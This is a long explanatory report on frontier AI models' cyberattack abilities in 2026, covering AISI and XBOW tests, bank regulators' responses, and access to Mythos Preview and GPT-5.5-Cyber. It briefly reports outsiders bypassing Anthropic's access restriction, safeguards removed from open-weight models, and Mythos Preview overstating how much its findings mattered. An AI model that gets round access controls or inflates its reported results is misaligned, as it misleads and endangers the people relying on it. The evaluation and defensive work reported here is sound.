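Both of AISI's ranges were easy targets in important ways. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the machines, and the usual defensive software was missing. The model also faced no penalty for setting off alarms. From the April runs, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

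Large banks have security staff who look for intruders and can shut off a machine that behaves oddly. A model that tries one approach after another, as it could on The Last Ones, might lose its access at the first alarm. AISI's results therefore gave no direct evidence that either model could take over a large bank's network, but they didn't rule it out. Mythos Preview was still making progress at the limit of 100 million tokens per run, and AISI expected it to do better with more. Banks had a more immediate reason to worry about the flaws Anthropic was finding in the operating systems and browsers they used.

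A small company with unpatched computers and no security team is much more like The Last Ones. An attacker would still need a way in, such as a stolen password, but the model could then do work that takes an expert 20 hours. A full-length run with Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $85. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Anthropic had announced that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model, or roughly $425 a run. At a success rate of six in ten, a complete takeover would cost an attacker about $700 on average.

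That attacker would first have to get hold of such a model without its safeguards. The most likely route is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't withdraw the copies. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The strongest, GLM-5.2, did about as well on the puzzles as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. At that gap, open models would match April's Mythos Preview by about November. AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether they would repeat a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

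In April, AISI advised organizations to take ordinary precautions: install updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep good logs. These measures would help poorly defended firms most, but they also matter to banks that have such firms as suppliers.

### Tests by other organizations

XBOW, a company that sells automated attack testing for websites, got access to Mythos Preview before the public announcement and assigned ten experts to test it. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the main test. XBOW sets up live sites running versions of open-source web applications with known flaws, then gives each model 80 actions to find a flaw and prove that it can be exploited. Mythos Preview missed 42 percent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55 percent fewer when both models could read the source code.

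The model was better at reading code than at probing a running website. Every flaw in the test was visible in the code, yet losing access to the live site hurt the model's results more than losing access to the code. XBOW's business is testing live sites, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the result makes sense because many real weaknesses come from how a company configures and combines its software, and a model that sees only the code can miss them.

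Mythos Preview's judgement was less impressive. When XBOW asked it whether various commands were safe to run against a customer's site, it was right 77.8 percent of the time, slightly less often than Opus 4.6. It often followed rules literally and missed their purpose. It also tended to overstate how much its findings mattered in practice, which fits with the lower severity ratings open-source maintainers later gave many of its reports.

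Accounting for cost narrowed Mythos Preview's advantage further. Ziegler found that, for the same money, running GPT-5.5 for longer was often better than running Mythos Preview briefly. This is useful to defenders with limited budgets, and also to attackers.

XBOW's test measures both finding a flaw and exploiting it. Two newer academic tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, give the model a description of a known flaw and measure only how well it can write an exploit. Anthropic worked with the researchers behind both to test Mythos Preview, because the public exploit tests available in April had been too easy for it. ExploitBench has 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and leaves the standard protections on. It scores how much control a model gains on a 16-step scale. ExploitGym has 898 flaws in V8, Linux and other programs, but it switches the protections off and counts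 only attempts in which the model can run code of its choice.

Epoch AI combined the two exploit tests with AISI's results and other tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five. The ranges overlap, so the exact gap between the two models is uncertain. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from the exploit tests, AISI's cyber ranges, and an Anthropic test of attacks on the programs that manage cryptocurrency.

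By July, British and American government institutes were also using ExploitBench. They included it in a joint study of a Chinese model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and found that the model was behind the leading closed American ones.

### The sceptics

Sceptics mostly disputed how much of this was new. Daniel Stenberg, whose curl project had got little from Mythos Preview, saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the AI tools curl had used before. The security start-up AISLE tested small open models on several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and reported that some of the models could recognize them. Sceptics argued that if cheap models could do this, Mythos Preview was hardly a turning point.

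Epoch AI answered both in June and accepted much of the criticism. It agreed that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. But several AI scanners had already checked curl's code before Mythos Preview did, so there was probably little left to find. AISLE's test was easier than the original task in another way, because recognizing a published flaw is simpler than finding an unknown one in a large program.

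Epoch AI found that 21 large organizations published 142 percent more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262 percent more in May. Some of that increase must come from greater effort, so it doesn't establish how much better Mythos Preview is than older models. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to its partners in Project Glasswing, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. XBOW's test is a more informative comparison because it gave the models equal numbers of actions. Mythos Preview clearly beat Opus 4.6 in that test, but its advantage over GPT-5.5 was smaller.

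The newsletter Point Estimate argued in *How good is Mythos?* that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were tied on every available test. It added that Mythos Preview's score on a Microsoft security test was almost exactly on the existing trend. Epoch AI's data weaken both points. Several of the tests were so easy for both models that neither could outscore the other, and some results, including the Microsoft one, came from the early version of Mythos Preview. The Microsoft test also asks models to write rules for detecting attacks, so it measures a defensive skill and is little evidence of their skill with exploits.

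Tenable, which sells vulnerability management tools, spent more than 500 hours with Mythos Preview and found its output noisy. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* says that the findings needed heavy checking and that continuous scanning could cost up to $500,000 a year per employee. By contrast, Cloudflare and the maintainers of curl had seen few false alarms. Tenable has a commercial interest in customers keeping their conventional scanners, but its complaint about checking is consistent with the backlog in Anthropic's figures.

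Others thought Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview for publicity, and pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without causing a catastrophe. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing of the model's attack skills, replied that the company wasn't trying to promote a single model. "Within a year, Mythos will probably look quite dumb," he said, adding that other developers might release equally capable models without safeguards. The absence of a catastrophe is limited evidence, because the public version of GPT-5.5 refused many hacking requests and the model was probably worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

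The sceptics had a strong case on finding flaws but a much weaker one on exploiting them, where the newer tests all favoured Mythos Preview. Their best evidence was also bad news for banks, because if cheap public models can find many of the same flaws, keeping Mythos Preview away from attackers protects them less than Anthropic's announcement suggested.

### AISI's measurements by December 2026

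By the end of the year, AISI had to replace its ranges. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated research company with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

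Some of April's limits still applied. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public would not get the same results. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching the network, and it was smaller than most company networks. A configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models had no passwords, but were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network.

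Tests on real software and hardware showed a similar jump but a clearer limit to what the models could do. In September, the security firm Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the firm's hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, which Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* classes as "Elite".

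## How regulators and banks reacted from April to June 2026

The US government warned the country's largest banks about Mythos Preview before any outside tester had published results. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and then Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the bank chiefs on April 7, the day Anthropic announced the model and six days before AISI published its first results. However, Anthropic had already briefed senior members of the government, according to an unnamed source in *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal.

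### The April 7 meeting

Two days later, Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) broke the news and named five chief executives whom Bessent and Powell had summoned to the Treasury: Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Jane Fraser of Citigroup, David Solomon of Goldman Sachs, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley and Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend. OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic’s Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks* reported that the bankers were already in Washington for a board meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which advocates for the largest lenders, and this makes the short notice a little less striking.

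Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, confirmed the meeting on Fox News. He said Bessent had brought the bankers to the Treasury with Powell and gone through the cyber risks "to make sure that they were aware of them". On April 27, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, confirmed that the meeting was about Mythos Preview and what it meant for cybersecurity. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026) called this type of discussion "extremely beneficial" for protecting the banking system.

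Anonymous sources gave reporters the other details, including the guest list. They said the aim was to make sure banks were taking precautions against this model and similar ones. Some thought Powell's presence showed that the concern was about the whole financial system and unrelated to the administration's fight with Anthropic.

Officials also encouraged banks to try the model on their own systems, according to *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal that relied largely on unnamed sources. Bowman did not mention this. If the story is right, the administration was recommending Anthropic's model to banks weeks after the Treasury dropped the company's products.

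Hassett also claimed that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision, so it is unclear how much the government influenced it.

None of the examples Anthropic had published specifically concerned a financial institution. The closest was a browser attack that let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. The worry about banks therefore started with software they share with everyone else.

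On the same day, the Treasury hosted a separate event for the financial industry about AI and productivity. Participants asked for flexible rules, according to the summary in the U.S. Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026), which doesn't mention Mythos Preview.

Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* criticized the meeting with the bank chiefs because it produced no rules, written record or public statement. The article argued that this could hurt the banks. Directors have a legal duty to act on serious warnings, and listed companies must disclose material cyber risks. If one of the five banks later suffered a breach, its shareholders could argue that the bank had ignored a warning from the country's two most senior financial officials, and neither side would have a written record of the warning.

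The article proposed that officials send each bank a confidential written summary after any such meeting. It conceded that agencies have reasons to avoid written records, since courts can demand them and they limit what agencies can do later. A summary would also have helped the thousands of banks that did not attend, if officials had shared it.

### How one flaw could spread through the financial system

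In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) set out in detail how a software flaw could become a problem for all banks rather than just one. They were less worried about new kinds of attack than about scale. Attackers with a capable model could find flaws in common software faster and use them against many more targets at once.

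Banks use the same operating systems, cloud services and open-source components as other companies, so one flaw can expose many of them on the same day. A model that can adapt an exploit to each network also leaves other banks less time to react after the first one is attacked.

*A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a July paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, estimates that a full attack using Mythos Preview would cost $5,000 to $10,000. That is more than ten times the roughly $425 that AISI's costs imply for a full-length run. AI companies charge less for text that a model reads repeatedly, which may explain the difference. Either amount is tiny compared with what a criminal might steal from a bank. The paper also estimates a cost of $50 to $100 for the cheapest models, but an attacker could pay that repeatedly for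 a weak model and still fail.

Banks share suppliers as well as code. In a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited a 2025 finding by Federal Reserve researchers that nearly all major financial institutions depend on many of the same cloud and security companies. An attacker who gets into one of these suppliers may be able to reach the banks that use it without breaking through the banks' own defences. Even if the attacker gets no further, the supplier may have to shut down its service, and all those banks would lose it at once.

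Small suppliers are a different worry because they often have few security staff. In *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advised companies to consider relying less on suppliers that can't demonstrate good security. But a bank can only check the suppliers it knows about. According to the U.S. Treasury, financial firms at its April 27 roundtable said that the risks from their suppliers' suppliers were largely outside their control.

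Large banks can't patch a shared flaw quickly. They need a complete list of their machines and programs, then enough trained people to test the update and install it everywhere. Skipping the tests is dangerous because a faulty update can stop payments just as an attack can. Some old systems get no updates because their makers no longer support them.

Old software used to have some protection because few attackers could read its programming languages. Adrian and colleagues warn that models can now find flaws in such code. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), published on May 7, says closed, industry-specific financial software is harder to attack than open-source code. Both claims can be right, because a model can't study a private program's source code until somebody leaks or steals it, but after that an old language is much less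 of an obstacle.

The number of patches was growing too. Aldasoro and colleagues counted almost 20 newly published critical vulnerabilities a day between April 1 and May 18, about twice the average for 2022 to 2025. They caution that such counts also reflect growth in the software industry and in security research.

The damage spreads beyond the banks that attackers break into because banks pay each other all day and rely on incoming money to make their own payments. If one large bank can't send what it owes, others may run short of cash. They then have to borrow or sell assets in a hurry, and if many of them sell at once, prices fall and institutions with no technical problem lose money too. The IMF lists both a shortage of cash and a fire sale among the possible results of an attack on several institutions.

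Adrian and colleagues give two examples of technical problems in payment systems spilling into financial markets: a 2025 outage at TARGET, which handles large payments in euros, and a 2023 fault in the Bank of England's equivalent. Neither was an AI attack, so the argument that payment failures can spread to markets doesn't depend on AI. Threats to American payment systems helped make Bessent worry about AI, according to Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*. Banks had been working with the Treasury and the Fed for years on other ways to move money during a severe outage, and models such as Mythos Preview made that work more urgent.

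The last danger is a loss of confidence. Customers who can't see their balances don't know whether their money is safe, and customers of other banks may wonder if their own bank will be next. A bank with plenty of assets can still run out of cash if enough people withdraw their money at once. Regulators make banks hold some capital against losses from cyberattacks and other operational problems, but capital can't restart a payment system.

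The IMF's May post gave no estimate of how likely this whole sequence was. Banks can interrupt it at several points, for instance by dividing their networks so an intruder in one part can't reach the rest, or by practising recovery. Adrian and colleagues recommend both but admit that such controls are costly and hard to install.

Aldasoro and colleagues explain why banks, if left alone, may spend too little on finding flaws in shared software. A bank that finds and reports a flaw protects all the other users, but it alone pays for the search. This is a reason for regulators to organize joint scanning and information sharing, whatever one thinks of Mythos Preview.

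### Warnings from central banks and international bodies

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said at Columbia University in April that Anthropic "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world ...". Business Today's *Anthropic's Mythos AI raises banking cyber risk concerns* (2026) also reports his more cautious follow-up, that the issue was how far the model could find vulnerabilities in other systems that attackers could use. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the IMF, warned the same month that the global financial system was not ready for AI's threats to cybersecurity, according to The Star's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI-powered threats to global financial system* (2026).

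British institutions sounded calmer at first. On April 22, an industry group convened by the Bank of England declared the sector "prepared" for these developments, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The group includes the institutions whose readiness was in question, so its statement is weak evidence that they were prepared.

On May 15, the Bank of England, the UK Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, published a firmer statement. They wrote that current AI models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do, at greater speed and lower cost, and that firms that had neglected basic security would become increasingly exposed. They told boards to learn about the risk and asked firms to fix vulnerabilities faster. But they explained in a closing note that the statement was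 not meant to introduce new expectations, so banks' formal obligations did not change.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, gave more specific advice. In a May 13 interview, *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (ECB, 2026), Frank Elderson, the vice-chair of its supervisory board, called Mythos Preview "a game-changer in cybersecurity". He said the model could quickly combine seemingly minor vulnerabilities into a serious attack, and could work backwards from a patch to an exploit in hours, where people had needed weeks. He said banks should therefore fix even minor flaws "right away" instead of leaving them for a later update round.

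This advice is hard to reconcile with that of the British authorities, who wanted firms to sort vulnerabilities by risk and deal with the most important first. Elderson's reasoning is sound, because a severity rating for a single flaw is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with several. But a bank that treats every flaw as urgent has no way to decide which patch to test first, and its engineers had more patches to test each month. Banks can follow both approaches only if they automate much of the work, as the British authorities suggested they should where appropriate.

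Elderson also said that euro area banks had no access to Mythos Preview, but that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction". He said they could search their systems with existing AI tools and watch what banks with access were doing. Two weeks later, the ECB's outgoing vice-president, Luis de Guindos, said banks needed to spend more on cybersecurity, and Reuters reported that the ECB had been questioning them for weeks about their preparations. In July, the ECB asked the chief executives of the large banks it supervises to submit plans by October 31 for dealing with AI-enabled attacks, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026).

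International bodies mostly worked on sharing information. Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 economies, including China. In May, Anthropic agreed to his request to brief the board's members on the vulnerabilities its model had found, according to National Technology News' *Global regulators seek Anthropic briefing over AI cyber threats*. On May 19, the finance ministers of the G7, a group of rich democracies, promised to share more information and map the risks. By August, the FSB (2026) had told G20 ministers that frontier AI might materially change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk.

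The IMF was particularly concerned about poorer countries. Their banks run much of the same software as banks in rich countries, but have fewer people to install patches and less access to the best defensive tools. Many also buy custom programs from small suppliers, who can take longer to fix flaws.

### What American regulators eased

American regulators mostly responded by easing demands on banks. On May 19, *Wall Street watchdogs pause some cyber exams after Mythos shock*, a Bloomberg story in the Miami Herald, reported that the Fed and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, were pausing some cyber examinations of the largest banks. Unnamed people said the regulators wanted to give the banks time to strengthen their systems. The OCC declined to comment, and the Fed had no immediate comment.

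The report didn't say how long the pause would last or which examinations it covered. The same people said that examiners were still in touch with the banks about cybersecurity and that a delay did not mean less oversight. The OCC was also trying out Mythos Preview. Nothing in the report suggests that regulators waived a security rule or offered the same relief to small banks.

This pause is easy to confuse with other changes that loosened bank supervision around the same time.

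| Change | Banks affected | Duration | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in some cyber examinations, reported May 19 | The largest | Not stated | Time to deal with flaws found by new models |
| Model-risk guidance narrowed to exclude generative AI and AI agents, April 17 | Banks under the Fed, the OCC or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | No end date given | Examiners had stretched the old guidance beyond its purpose |
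| Narrower definition of an "unsafe or unsound" practice, proposed October 2025 | Banks under the OCC or the FDIC | Lasting, if adopted | Part of a wider change in supervision that began before Mythos Preview |

A reasonable argument for the pause is that examinations take up the time of banks' security staff, who in May were busy with the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. But examiners also check whether banks have fixed their flaws. A delay of a few weeks would probably do little harm, but an open-ended one would leave regulators relying more on what the banks told them.

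The Treasury held the last of its four AI roundtables on May 19, the day the pause became public. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of regulators chaired by Bessent, ran the series, which began in March, before Anthropic announced the model. The Treasury said the last session was mainly about economic growth, jobs and competition with other countries. Cybersecurity came up when participants complained that they didn't know how regulators would treat AI tools used for defence. Some asked for regulatory relief to help them experiment, such as more time to report activity they discover while developing language models.

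The session on April 27 had dealt with cybersecurity more directly. Firms wanted agencies to agree on when and how they should report incidents, and suggested that regulators avoid punishing firms that reported promptly. They also asked for ways to share data on AI-related cyber risks across industries. The official summaries do not name the firms that made these requests, so it is impossible to tell how widely the industry supported them.

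### Inside the banks

Some executives at the big American banks were alarmed at how quickly Mythos Preview found weaknesses in code. After several weeks of testing, some of the panic had given way to "a long to-do list", according to the Miami Herald. Several banks with access had set up secretive teams to use the model, and many were working directly with intelligence agencies to map the threats. Dimon said in mid-May that JPMorgan had hundreds of people working on the problem full time.

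Reuters reported that month that large American banks were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses the model had flagged, according to Insurance Journal (2026). This is more direct evidence than Anthropic's examples because it concerns the banks' own systems. But it is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the weaknesses were, and the model's severity ratings for open-source software had often been too high.

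The banks couldn't do all this work alone, because they don't control much of the software they run. Solomon said in April that Goldman Sachs was working with security companies, and Dimon said JPMorgan was working with suppliers and other banks.

Smaller banks were in a weaker position. Bowman said banks "of all sizes" had expressed concern about access to Mythos Preview, and acknowledged more generally that small banks may lack large banks' resources. Participants at the May 19 roundtable suggested that industry and government work together on smaller institutions' access to AI. A small bank that buys most of its software may have little code of its own for a model to examine, so it could benefit more if its suppliers used the model well than if it had access itself.

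Sullivan & Cromwell advised companies to patch faster, check suppliers, limit access and watch for intruders. The firm said none of these measures was new. The new models mainly reduced the time companies had to carry them out.

### Warren's letter and the case against deregulation

Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Bessent on June 3, the day after Trump signed the executive order. She said the administration was weakening supervision just as the danger grew. She complained that the Treasury had "merely convened a meeting" and had asked for access to the model while continuing to deregulate.

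Part of Warren's case was about staff cuts. The government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had lost almost a third of its workforce in 2025, and she cited a report that the Fed planned to cut its supervision staff by 30 percent. CISA scans organizations' internet-facing systems for vulnerabilities and sends them confidential advice. JPMorgan can probably manage without that service, but a small bank may have few other sources of expert help, so cuts at CISA could widen the gap between large and small banks.

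Warren's other main objection was to the proposed definition of unsafe or unsound practices. Under the proposal, examiners could act on a weakness only if it was likely to cause material harm to a bank's finances; possible harm would no longer be enough. Warren argued that a flaw that has been found but not yet exploited may not count as "likely" to do damage.

If models like Mythos Preview make a known flaw much easier to exploit, an examiner can more easily argue that an attack is likely. But the examiner would still have to show that the attack would materially harm the bank's finances, which is hard for a single flaw at a bank with hundreds of billions of dollars in assets. Warren's objection is therefore strongest for flaws that would do modest damage to each bank but affect many banks at once, the situation that worried the IMF.

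Warren asked Bessent eight questions and requested answers by June 16. They included whether Mythos Preview had affected the Treasury's guidance to the OCC and the FDIC on the proposed rule, and what the Treasury had done to protect financial institutions from attacks that exploit zero-days.

The Treasury had made the opposite case in general terms when it closed its roundtable series. In *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series*, Christina Skinner, the official responsible for the stability council, argued that rules from a different era can make firms reluctant to innovate, and that this reluctance can itself threaten financial stability. She said that banks that can't use tools to improve their security leave the whole economy worse off. She was not replying to Warren and did not address the staff cuts.

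The two sides were partly addressing different issues. Clearer rules for defensive AI tools could help banks find flaws sooner, as Skinner wanted, without requiring fewer examiners or a smaller CISA. Neither Warren nor the Treasury offered evidence that the supervisory changes had made any particular bank more or less secure.

### Harm to banks by early June

The main public warnings described possible harm. Warren's letter, the IMF's May post, Elderson's interview and the British statement named no bank that attackers had harmed using Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 or a similar model. The IMF noted in May that such abilities were not yet widely available, which would help explain the lack of cases.

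Banks had a serious problem with ordinary attacks. Warren cited figures showing that financial firms suffered more data breaches than any other industry in 2025, for the second year running. Adrian and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike, which found that activity by attackers using AI rose 89 percent between 2024 and 2025. The average time intruders took to move from the first machine they broke into to another fell to 29 minutes. All of this happened before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the figures show that attackers were already getting faster but don't measure what the new models added.

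Shares in several cybersecurity companies fell sharply after the announcement. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, many people took the drop as a sign that investors expected AI to make the companies' products obsolete.

The public record could also miss real cases. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that breach data are incomplete and contain more information about the type of attack than the tools used, partly because attackers don't report their tools. A bank may work out which flaw an intruder exploited without learning whether a person or a model wrote the exploit.

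## Who was given access to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber

By the end of May 2026, several of America's largest banks were using Mythos Preview. Banks in London and Tokyo were still asking for it, and most small American banks were unlikely to get it. Anthropic had picked the first users itself, but the White House soon had a say in who got access next. OpenAI took applications for GPT-5.5-Cyber and had already released the underlying model to the public.

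### Project Glasswing's members and terms

Anthropic named its launch partners on April 7: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. JPMorgan was the only bank. Most of the others make widely used software or equipment, so when they fix a flaw in their products, their customers can install the fix. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, which it did not name.

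Members could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and to run test attacks on their own systems. Anthropic expected them to share what they learned with each other as far as they could. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if split evenly among 50 partners. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organizations.

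Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It hoped to release other models of similar ability once it could reliably detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test new safeguards on a less risky Opus model first. On May 22, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had yet developed safeguards strong enough for a public release of models that capable.

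A small group in a private online forum had already bypassed the restriction and got into Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, Lowenkron and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. Keeping a model off the market doesn't help much if outsiders can get in through someone's account, and every new partner adds accounts to protect. Anthropic told the organizations it admitted in June that they had to meet its security requirements before starting.

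### Eleven, 40 or 50 partners

Published counts of the partners range from 11 to about 50, mostly because people were counting different groups. Anthropic's announcement lists 12 names including its own, which leaves 11 outside partners. The "over 40" further organizations bring the total to a little more than 50, and Anthropic has since used "approximately 50" for the whole group.

The figure of about 40 covers only the additional organizations, but many news reports used it for everyone with access. In April, Axios wrote that Anthropic had restricted the model to around 40 organizations and had announced only 12 of them. A month later, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* described Project Glasswing as a smaller group within the 40. Anthropic's own texts don't support either description.

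The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reported that around 50 organizations had access by the end of April, apparently including at least one intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA).

### American banks and federal agencies

At least six American banks, all of them very large, reportedly had access to Mythos Preview. JPMorgan was the only bank on the public list, and in May S&P Global still described it as the only one in the initial group. Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley also had access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources and company executives. BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, told Axios in mid-April that the bank had early access to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber models.

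The NSA was using Mythos Preview by April 19, even though its parent department, the Pentagon, was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, was reportedly trying the model too. But CISA, which advises banks, hospitals and utilities on their defences, had received only a briefing, Axios reported on April 21.

The Treasury made its own request for access to Mythos in mid-April. Sam Corcos, its chief information officer, hoped to get the model within the week so that staff could look for vulnerabilities, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Department Wants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*. Corcos had discussed the model with the Treasury's cybersecurity team the week before and told staff to be ready for threats from powerful AI systems. A week after the request became public, the Treasury was still negotiating.

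Despite the February ban, Anthropic could still do business with the government while its lawsuit continued, except for Pentagon contracts, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). One administration official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use the company's tools. Another accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" to win friends in government. Around the same time, Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, emailed Cabinet departments that the White House budget office was setting up protections so they could use Mythos. He did not promise them access or give a date, according to the Miami Herald.

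CISA had to wait until June for access to Mythos Preview. Even then, the White House's cyber director had not set clear parameters for how the agency should use the model, an official told Defense One (*CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, 2026). The delay mattered beyond the government because infrastructure operators often look to CISA to tell them which threats to deal with first.

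At the end of April, Anthropic wanted to give roughly 70 more companies and organizations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to about 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The White House objected. Officials reportedly worried about security and that Anthropic had too little computing power to serve more customers without slowing the government's own use. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was still talking to the government about adding others, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

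If the worry about computing power was real, the government was competing with hospitals and utilities for time on the model. Whatever the reason, Anthropic announced no large expansion for another month. On June 2, the day Trump signed the executive order, Anthropic said it was admitting about 150 new organizations in more than 15 countries, more than twice the number the White House had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the decision came after the company had worked closely with partners and the US government for several weeks, but doesn't explain what had changed officials' minds.

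### Banks abroad

Britain had access to Mythos Preview through AISI from the start, but its banks did not. O'Donoghue's *UK banks seek access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* reported that Barclays, Lloyds and NatWest were among the banks asking for it in April. Anthropic was apparently ready to give them access, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ready to Offer Mythos to British Banks* on April 16.

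British banks were still waiting for access to Mythos Preview six weeks later. The Bank of England's Andrew Bailey said on May 29 that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis, but that the matter had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration", Reuters reported. He could not explain why the process differed between AI companies. By July, only a very small number of banks in Britain had gained access, and most of those were British arms of American banks, according to a report carried by Euronext.

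Officials from Japan's three largest banks, MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corp. and Mizuho Bank, met Bessent in Tokyo on May 12 to seek access to Mythos Preview, and the American side signalled that it would look favourably on the request, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. The next day, Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026) cited one source for that timing. At the end of May, the banks were still trying to get Mythos Preview and expected to receive OpenAI's new model in the meantime, according to Jiji Press' *Japan’s 3 Megabanks to Gain Access to OpenAI’s New AI Model* (2026).

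So a foreign bank that wanted Mythos Preview needed agreement from Anthropic and, in practice, from the US government. Bessent was discussing access with foreign banks weeks before any order gave the government a formal role in choosing who got such models.

At least one bank outside the programme accepted the limits. Christian Sewing, who runs Deutsche Bank, said in April that "of course everyone is trying to gain access" but thought it right to restrict the model for the time being, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

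### OpenAI's three levels

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 because its models refuse requests that look like hacking, and security workers routinely make such requests. For example, a defender may need to attack a copy of the software to find out whether a patch works. The programme checks who users are and then relaxes some of the refusals for them.

A week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model at the time, for users who passed further checks. GPT-5.5 came out later in April, and on May 7 OpenAI opened GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure as a limited preview. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access available from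 then on.

| Level | Who could use it | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | General use, with the standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | Most defensive work, such as reviewing code, studying malware and checking patches |
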